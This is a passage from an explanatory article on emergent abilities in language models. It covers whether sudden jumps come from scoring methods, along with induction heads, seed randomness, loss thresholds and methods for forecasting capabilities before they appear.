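The format of the questions mattered more. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter, and small models strongly tend to choose A. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, accuracy rose more smoothly with compute, even though each answer was still scored as either right or wrong.

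Training older models on multiple-choice questions produced a similar result. Without this training, the models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pretraining. After training on 64,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute. A simple trend in compute then explained 95 percent of the variation in accuracy, up from 63 percent.

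So the jump on MMLU at around 10²² FLOP was largely a jump in the ability to answer lettered questions, while the models' knowledge had been growing more steadily. Someone who saw only the original graph could easily have concluded that the models had suddenly learned law and history. This supports the suspicion that tests can create jumps, but here the cause was the format of the questions, not the mathematics of the score.

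*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps.

### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

The argument bears most directly on sharpness, one of the three meanings of "emergent". It has no bearing on whether an ability was unplanned, and its implications for predictability are more disputed.

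Wei mainly replies that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving some credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not very useful. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Barak, 2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both descriptions are true, but the chance of clearing the hurdle matters more to someone who needs to get over it.

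Many useful tasks require every step in a long series to go right. If a model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it will complete a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will complete the task about 82 percent of the time. A company that wanted to automate the task would see a sudden change in the model's usefulness, even though the model made steady progress on each step.

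Still, even a low success rate can be useful when someone can check the answers and try again. A model with p = 0.7 gets a five-token answer right only 17 percent of the time, but in ten independent attempts it has an 84 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker who can tell whether an exploit has worked might get a lot of use out of a model that usually fails. A safety tester who gave the model only one attempt at each task could badly underestimate what it can do.

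Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford don't deny that exact answers matter, but they think a smooth measure could help predict when models will start giving them. CSET objects that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps. It's much easier to find a measure that smooths out a known jump than to choose one beforehand and use it to predict when a model will succeed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford work doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show abrupt improvement, or when.

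Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict exact match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The loss on his team's six BIG-Bench tasks had improved in the smaller models, yet the team couldn't use it to predict when the other scores would jump. Researchers have since had some success with such forecasts.

Schaeffer's comments to the press went further than the paper. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The paper claims only that some reported jumps appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities.

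To predict a dangerous ability, someone would have to think of it, find a measure that improves smoothly, and test enough models before the jump. Sums are an easy case because everyone knows that an answer consists of digits. CSET gives a much harder case, a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers wrote plans for biological attacks, some with help from a language model. It isn't obvious what to measure in today's models to predict when a future one would make those plans significantly better. Barak notes that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Even someone who could forecast a model's loss exactly might not know which new tasks it could do.

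## Jumps that remain under continuous measures

A jump created by the scoring method should disappear when researchers use a smooth measure and test enough models or checkpoints, but for some abilities the jump remains. The probability a model gives to the right token can rise sharply during a small part of one training run, and two models that differ only in their random seed can end up performing very differently. Most of the good evidence concerns simple skills in small models, such as repeating a word from earlier in the text.

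### Induction heads

The first clear case involves attention, the process by which most language models use earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. A head that spreads its weight evenly passes on an average of the information from all the tokens so far, while one that puts nearly all its weight on a single token passes on information almost entirely from that token.

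Suppose a story introduces Inspector Valdane, and a page later the word "Inspector" appears again. If each word is one token, a model can use two attention heads to predict "Valdane", even if the name never appeared in its training data. The first head, in an earlier layer, always attends to the previous token, so it adds information about "Inspector" to the model's representation of "Valdane". At the second "Inspector", the other head, called an induction head, attends to the token that followed "Inspector" last time and raises the probability of "Valdane". The same pair of heads works for any repeated sequence, including one made of random tokens.

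Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training, with dozens of checkpoints for many of them. To measure how much a model benefited from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this benefit appeared during a short period early in training, as induction heads formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts that period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The change even made a small bump in the overall loss curve.

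A scoring threshold can't explain this jump, because the measure is the difference between two losses. The jump also isn't an artifact of comparing a few widely spaced models.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, and these models never made the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that each token automatically carried information about the previous one, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. Switching off induction heads in small trained models also greatly reduced how much they benefited from context. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the researchers describe their overall case as preliminary and indirect.

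*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that some induction heads later turn into a different kind of head, which comes to dominate few-shot learning. It also describes controlled experiments by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, on how induction heads form. Many heads became induction heads gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change, so a model's abilities can change suddenly without a sudden change in any one part of it.

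Induction heads form abruptly during training, but they form in small models too, so they are a poor example of an ability that only large models have. They don't explain why an ability would first appear at 100 billion parameters.

### Learning where to attend

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connected jumps during training with differences between model sizes. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, and each run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

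In one task, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. The researchers counted the skill as learned when the model gave the missing token the highest probability. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size.

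Counting only the most probable choice imposes a threshold that can create a false jump, so the researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token. It stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. Attention patterns changed at the same time. One head, which had spread its weight almost evenly, now put it on the previous token, and another put its weight on the token to copy.

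To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They recorded each head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint and forced the same head in the earlier one to use it, without changing any parameters. They tried this with one head at a time, picked the 16 heads that changed the correct token's probability most, and then replaced all 16 patterns together. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's ability, which suggests that the earlier model could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens.

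That is good causal evidence, but the task makes it look a little stronger than it is. When a model only has to copy a token, the main difficulty is finding the right one. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected.

They found similar changes in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something, as in "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". At the end of that kind of sentence, one attention head put much of its weight on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

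The jumps came at different times for different prompts, even within the same task, so the researchers mainly analysed one prompt at a time. A test that averaged over many prompts would show a gentler rise. Benchmarks can therefore obscure real jumps, as well as make smooth progress look sudden.

These results also suggest why an ability can seem to require a certain size. Models learn a skill at partly random times, and small models tend to learn it later. If developers stop training after the large models have learned the skill but before most of the small ones have, a graph of final scores will show a jump between sizes.

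### Why the right pattern can take so long to find

To study what makes attention patterns hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues made up a task with a known solution. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three particular input bits and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The model's loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Each drop came when the model learned which input bits determined one of the output bits.

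Finding two of the three bits doesn't lower a model's loss, because the third still leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1. In addition problems, by contrast, partial knowledge of the sum already lowers the loss.

The number of possible patterns also grows quickly. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, 12,870 to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 from 32. With 32 input bits, models usually learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or all 32. Even with 16 input bits, a model made almost no progress when each output depended on eight of them. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

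Longer inputs made learning slower even when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models learned it easily with short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512 cells. As before, pushing attention towards the right cells removed the delay. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that induction heads form more slowly when the context is longer.

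Adding heads consistently improved performance on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for patterns separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the right one. This would help explain why larger models learn sooner. A different kind of network, MLP-Mixer, learned the bit task about ten times faster but did worse on the rows of cells. Training on artificial sequences before ordinary text also seemed to make some skills appear earlier.

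### When the seed decides

If luck affects when a model learns a skill, a graph with one training run at each size can be misleading. Suppose a model either learns a task and scores 90 percent or fails to learn it and scores 5 percent. Larger models are more likely to succeed:

| Model size | Runs that learn the task | Average score over many runs | Possible scores from one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|
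| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 13.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5 | 90 |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5 | 90 |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81.5 | 90 |

The average rises in equal steps, but a developer who trains only one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5 to 90. A smoother scoring method wouldn't remove the jump, because a model that failed to learn the task really is bad at it. The developer would need to train more models of each size to see the steady rise.

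In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and four colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs changed gradually.

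The scores also fell into two groups when the team measured the highest loss on any single token in each answer. This measure has no threshold, so exact-match scoring didn't create the groups.

Size did set a limit, however. Very successful runs first appeared abruptly, when models had three layers, or two heads per layer. Success became the most common result only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one model per size could easily overestimate the smallest size at which a model can learn the task.

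Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so the team used a cheaper method to test exam questions. Eighty times, they took an open model with 500 million parameters, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random values, and trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25 percent or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better on the same mix. The smaller copies' losses on MMLU also split into groups, though their ordinary training losses did not. This is evidence that learning the format can be all or nothing, but weaker evidence about whether models learn law or history that way.

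Another experiment trained models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The cook who hasn't eaten has left" becomes "Has the cook who hasn't eaten left?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would wrongly move "hasn't". All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules. With one mix of training sentences, most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100 percent on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently.

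Changes in the odds that a run succeeds can also explain why larger models sometimes do worse before they do better, a pattern that is hard to explain with the argument about scoring. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as models got wider. The successful runs improved steadily throughout, and average accuracy dipped because the share of runs that succeeded temporarily fell.

Luck doesn't always matter this much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages in runs with different seeds, though a few runs differed substantially. Zhao's team deliberately looked near the point where models begin to succeed, where one would expect luck to matter most.

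### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a larger one trained on less. The researchers trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with the same vocabulary and basic design. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions.

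Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Models did no better than chance on these four until the loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to climb.

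Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. When the amount of training text is fixed, a threshold in loss is also a threshold in model size. If Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law applied to these models, a loss of 2.2 would correspond to about 2.7 billion parameters. With more or better data, a smaller model can cross the threshold, which helps explain why the apparent size threshold for an ability can differ so much between model families. For example, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

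The researchers checked whether the threshold on the two exams came from scoring answers as right or wrong. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, here summed over all four options, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each option a probability of 25 percent. As with LaMDA, models can improve this much just by becoming less overconfident.

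This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain the exam threshold. It's weaker evidence for the maths problems, which take several steps to answer and which the researchers scored only by exact match. The exam threshold may partly reflect models learning to answer lettered questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for MMLU. However, models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar question format, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues think the exams were simply harder.

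Their graphs show a flat line that turns into a slope, which is less abrupt than the jumps in single-token probabilities. Their definition doesn't require a steep rise either. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their data and vocabulary, so nobody can apply it directly to another developer's model.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

A jump in one skill may barely affect the average loss over billions of tokens. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such jumps. Training changes a model's parameters mainly along a limited number of directions. POLCA estimates how much movement along each direction changes the loss on each example, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. In experiments with arithmetic and English text, it found groups that corresponded to recognisable skills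 and improved suddenly, even though the overall loss curve was smooth.

This method has the advantage that nobody has to choose the skills in advance, but a search through many groups and directions could turn up some sudden changes by chance. It therefore matters whether they recur across training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study by Chang and colleagues that tracked a million tokens across five pretraining runs. The loss on some individual tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points in different runs.

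Even one short answer can involve two separate jumps. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on several number sequences, each with its own hidden rule. They cut the sequences into labelled pieces and mixed them together. When a label showed that an earlier sequence was about to resume, the models had to predict what came next. They learned to predict the second entry after the label much earlier in training than the first.

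The first entry was harder because the model had to use the label to work out which sequence was resuming. For the second entry, it could also use the first. The researchers measured squared error, a continuous measure, so a scoring threshold didn't create the gap. They found a similar gap in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model that could continue a translation earlier in training than it could start one.

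### How many jumps can make a smooth scaling law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to reconcile sudden skills with smooth scaling laws. They suggest that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. The most useful ones come first, and their frequencies follow a power law:

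share of tokens that need skill k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Suppose that α is 1 and each token needs exactly one skill. The first skill then accounts for about 61 percent of tokens, the second for 15 percent and the third for 7 percent. Suppose also that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from 1 to 0. The average loss is then just the share of tokens whose skill the model hasn't learned:

| Skills learned | Average loss | Tokens that need the next skill |
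|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.50% |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.14% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.04% |
| 80 | 0.008 | 0.01% |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the loss roughly halves. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though the model learns each skill all at once. When it learns its 11th skill, the loss on the relevant tokens falls from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls only from 0.058 to 0.053.

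If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters can hold twice as many skills, so the loss follows the same power law in model size. Learning twice as many skills takes about four times as much text, because later skills are rarer. For example, if a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it will need about 16,000 tokens to learn the 10th skill and about 66,000 to learn the 20th. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why a larger model helps less when unique text is scarce, since rereading the same text doesn't add new rare skills.

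Exponents measured in real models are much smaller than 1. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the first six sizes of Pythia, leaving out the seventh because it didn't fit the trend. On their theory, doubling the number of skills would reduce the avoidable part of the loss by only about 6 percent, and halving that part would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

The researchers first tested the idea on 500 artificial bit puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows the process can happen, but the researchers had built the data to fit the theory.

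The evidence from real text is mixed. Pythia's loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, so each new quantum helps a little. That's plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any smooth curve.

The theory also gets some details wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The theory may also rely too much on frequency to explain the order in which models learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other work in which some skills depend on earlier ones, and language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A common skill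 might therefore come late because it depends on a rare one.

### Small models and simple skills

Baherwani and colleagues tested no model above 410 million parameters, and they say it's an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Du and colleagues trained much larger models, but they didn't repeat the largest runs with different seeds or look for the internal changes behind the threshold. A frontier developer who sees a new ability in a single run usually can't tell whether models of that size always learn it or whether this run was lucky.

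It's also hard to know whether complex abilities appear suddenly when the simple skills behind them do. An exam draws on thousands of pieces of knowledge, and if a model learns them at different times, its score could rise smoothly even if it learns each one suddenly. But one missing skill can make an attack on a computer network fail, so a model might succeed only when it has learned the last skill it needs. Nobody has broken a complex ability into its component skills and tracked each one through a frontier model's training.

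## Forecasting abilities before they appear

How far ahead anyone can forecast an ability depends mainly on what existing models can already do. If small models do somewhat better than chance at a task, forecasts can extend to much larger models. If every existing model performs at chance, the best-tested method works for models trained with up to about four times as much compute. No method forecasts an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

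### A forecast that failed

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, the test of word meanings, because of its design or training objective. PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design, later scored above chance.

Other results had seemed to support their suspicion. Wei and colleagues note that Chinchilla, which was trained with more compute than GPT-3, also scored at chance. GPT-3 did reach about 55 percent on one set of questions when the prompt included several examples, but the gain didn't seem to come from the model's size, and it disappeared on the official test.

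PaLM's success shows that a redesign wasn't necessary, though one might also have worked. The mistake was to conclude that scale wouldn't help because performance stayed at chance as models grew. Performance would look the same whether models were about to learn the task or would never learn it.

Wei and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson, calling the tasks that models couldn't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". These included dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. This guess is reasonable, but it gives no date and almost no result could refute it.

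### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

Since loss is so predictable, a forecaster might predict the loss on the right answer and convert it into accuracy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step where this fails. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' scores on each question tracked their training compute.

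On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high when the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

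Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong answers 0.01. It chooses correctly, and the right answer has 40 percent of the four options' total probability. A larger model gives the right answer 0.20, one wrong answer 0.30, and the other two 0.05 each. The right answer is now ten times as probable, and the loss on it has fallen from 3.91 to 1.61. But its share of the total has dropped to 33 percent, and the larger model gets the question wrong because one wrong answer is more probable.

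Real models behave somewhat like this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but models that gave the right answer the same probability could give wrong answers probabilities that differed by several orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them can overtake the right one. Forecasting accuracy this way would require predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, and it's unclear whether that is possible.

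The Brier score didn't solve the problem. Three of the same researchers had used it in 2023 to make jumps look smooth, but it tracked compute only somewhat better than accuracy did, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. So a smooth measure isn't necessarily a predictable one. This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests, since a written answer has no fixed list of wrong options.

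### Moving the jump to smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast abilities using models that still scored near chance. They got more information from these models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of the task.

They assume that a score stays flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E, then rises in a straight line:

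score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score before the ability appears, and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. This is the kind of loss threshold that Du and colleagues found, and the aim is to predict E before any model reaches it. The method has four steps:

1. Take many checkpoints of a small model that scores near chance on the task when given a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data. The fine-tuned copies begin to succeed at a higher loss, so the ability appears in weaker models. More data moves that point further.
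3. Fit a curve to the shift, E = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples.
4. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The value of E there is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

For example, suppose models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 125. Each eightfold cut in data lowers this threshold by 0.1, so models given a prompt with five examples should begin to succeed at a loss of about 1.85.

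Snell and colleagues made forecasts from an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. They used four tests: MMLU, the maths problems in GSM8K, the common-sense questions in CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which measures whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value. The researchers then removed the best checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. The ability appeared at 4.3 times the compute of the earliest successful forecast for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

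If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, those horizons give five to eleven months of warning. PaLM had about five times Chinchilla's compute and eight times GPT-3's, so this method might not have corrected the forecast about Word in Context. By comparison, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already do the tasks to some extent.

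An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues tried their method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent. They forecast that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to roughly 325 billion parameters, more than four times the size of that model, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Many of the errors in the main tests were well below 0.1, but Snell and colleagues had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check the APPS forecast.

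It's also unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a skill or just brings out one the model already has. On MMLU, it may largely teach models to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found accounts for much of the original jump in scores. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of AI agents. Advance warning would often matter most for those tasks.

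### How often a simple curve fits

Once models score above chance, forecasters usually fit a simple curve from loss to test score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how well such curves described an earlier team's results on 46 tasks. The curves fit closely on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

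The 61 percent figure may overstate how many abilities are unpredictable, because some tasks may show no trend only because the models tested were too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but another group covering a wider range of losses showed one. The 39 percent figure may also be too high, because Lourie and colleagues counted how often a curve described known results, and predicting new results is harder.

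Small choices in the setup also changed the results. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in one team's experiments but changed direction in another's, which used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. The text used to measure loss mattered too. When researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other.

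In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) present a more flexible formula that can fit more of these shapes. It covers model size, data, training steps and other settings together, and allows the curve to bend or reverse. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas. But they have to estimate the position and sharpness of each bend from data, and results from well before a bend may provide very little information about it.

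### Forecasting from more than the average loss

Two methods from 2026 use information that the average loss leaves out. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the scores of language models during training. Its inputs are a model's test scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of ordinary text. The network learned from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks.

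Given the first 20 percent of a new run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data, including models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model it was trained on had 1 billion. Its 80 percent ranges contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time.

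Part of the low error comes from tasks on which scores hardly change. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. On HellaSwag, the gap was much wider, at 6.6 points compared with 0.5. The network also needs data from the first fifth of a model's training run, so a developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict what a model will do before training begins.

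In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for early signs of an ability in the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a correct solution. They give the model a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model and record, for example, whether each next token is among the five the model rates most probable. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the key steps of a correct solution.

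Patel and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On the easier half of the ARC science questions, it was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1. These results come from a single training run, and they do not include forecasts of accuracy on harder reasoning tests.

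Both methods follow one model through its training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the score developers can reach after post-training, given the amount of compute used in pretraining. It uses data from thousands of open models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models at each level of compute fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 54 percent on a set of hard maths problems and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

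They fitted these limits to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This result is useful for planning, but the forecast is limited. The researchers compared models only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they were predicting the performance of newer models, not larger ones. When they ignored compute, the average error across all six benchmarks was 3.6 points, not hugely worse than the 2.2 points with compute included.

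Maths was the clearest exception, because the limit kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3 percent to 94 percent between the earliest and latest in their data. Some of the later models may have trained on more text, but better training methods probably explain much of the rise. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed this, and progress on training methods is much harder to extrapolate than spending on compute.

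### Whether skills arrive in a stable order

Forecasters who can't predict when an ability will appear might still be able to predict which abilities will appear before it. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that different models learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as writing a word in uppercase or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combine several steps, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They tracked performance on these tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

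Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder tasks with several steps. The researchers ranked tasks by when each model first passed 80 percent accuracy and compared the rankings for 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest was 0.64.

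The result depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed level, the agreement fell substantially. The fixed level seems better, since a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still doing the task badly. But the tasks a model never learned all tie for last in its ranking, so the correlation partly reflects agreement about which tasks were too hard.

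In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before only one part, and in three it appeared before both. A safety tester therefore couldn't rule out a complex ability just because a model had failed at one of its parts.

Liu and colleagues could also predict how a model's score on a combined task had changed during training without testing the task at each checkpoint. They did this by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on others. Their predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. But they measured that activity only on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method is good for reconstructing how a skill developed but can't be used on a skill that no model has yet.

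A stable order is most useful for forecasting a model's abilities when other models have already gone further. If earlier models learned translation soon after learning plurals, a new one probably will too, although the timing varied between models. No earlier model has gone further than a frontier model, so nobody has seen which abilities come next. All these tasks are also far simpler than a task like writing an exploit.

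### Abilities nobody has thought to test

Each of these methods requires a task chosen in advance. Snell and colleagues need examples of it for fine-tuning, Patel and colleagues need solutions to it, and Hu and colleagues need scores on it from early in the run. Marosi and Antal could predict how quickly a chess model would learn a withheld skill, but they also knew beforehand which skill that was.

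Researchers have made more progress on predicting when models will solve a chosen task than on predicting whether they ever will. If fine-tuning lifts a weak model above chance, that is good evidence that a larger model will solve the task without fine-tuning, and the size of the improvement gives a rough estimate of when. If fine-tuning has no effect, researchers have no improvement to extrapolate from. The task may be impossible for models of that kind, or just too far off, as Word in Context turned out to be for GPT-3.

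Better curves won't help researchers find abilities that nobody has thought to test. Hu and colleagues' network did well on 13 tasks absent from its training data, but people had already written those tasks and scored the early checkpoints on them. Nobody anticipated in-context learning, so there was no series of scores from which to forecast it.

Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can do from a few examples. These forecasting methods may help once someone has imagined a new ability and written a test for it. Until then, the only way to discover the ability is to search a model that already has it.

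## Means of producing and finding abilities on purpose

Cultivation is deliberate effort to make unplanned abilities appear in a model or to find those already present, for example by searching a trained model for abilities that nobody has tested. Training a model for a named task, as OpenAI did when it collected Python files to train Codex, is not cultivation. Scaling up alone is not cultivation either, because a developer who trains a bigger model to lower its loss may well get new abilities but has done nothing to get more of them from the same compute or to notice them.

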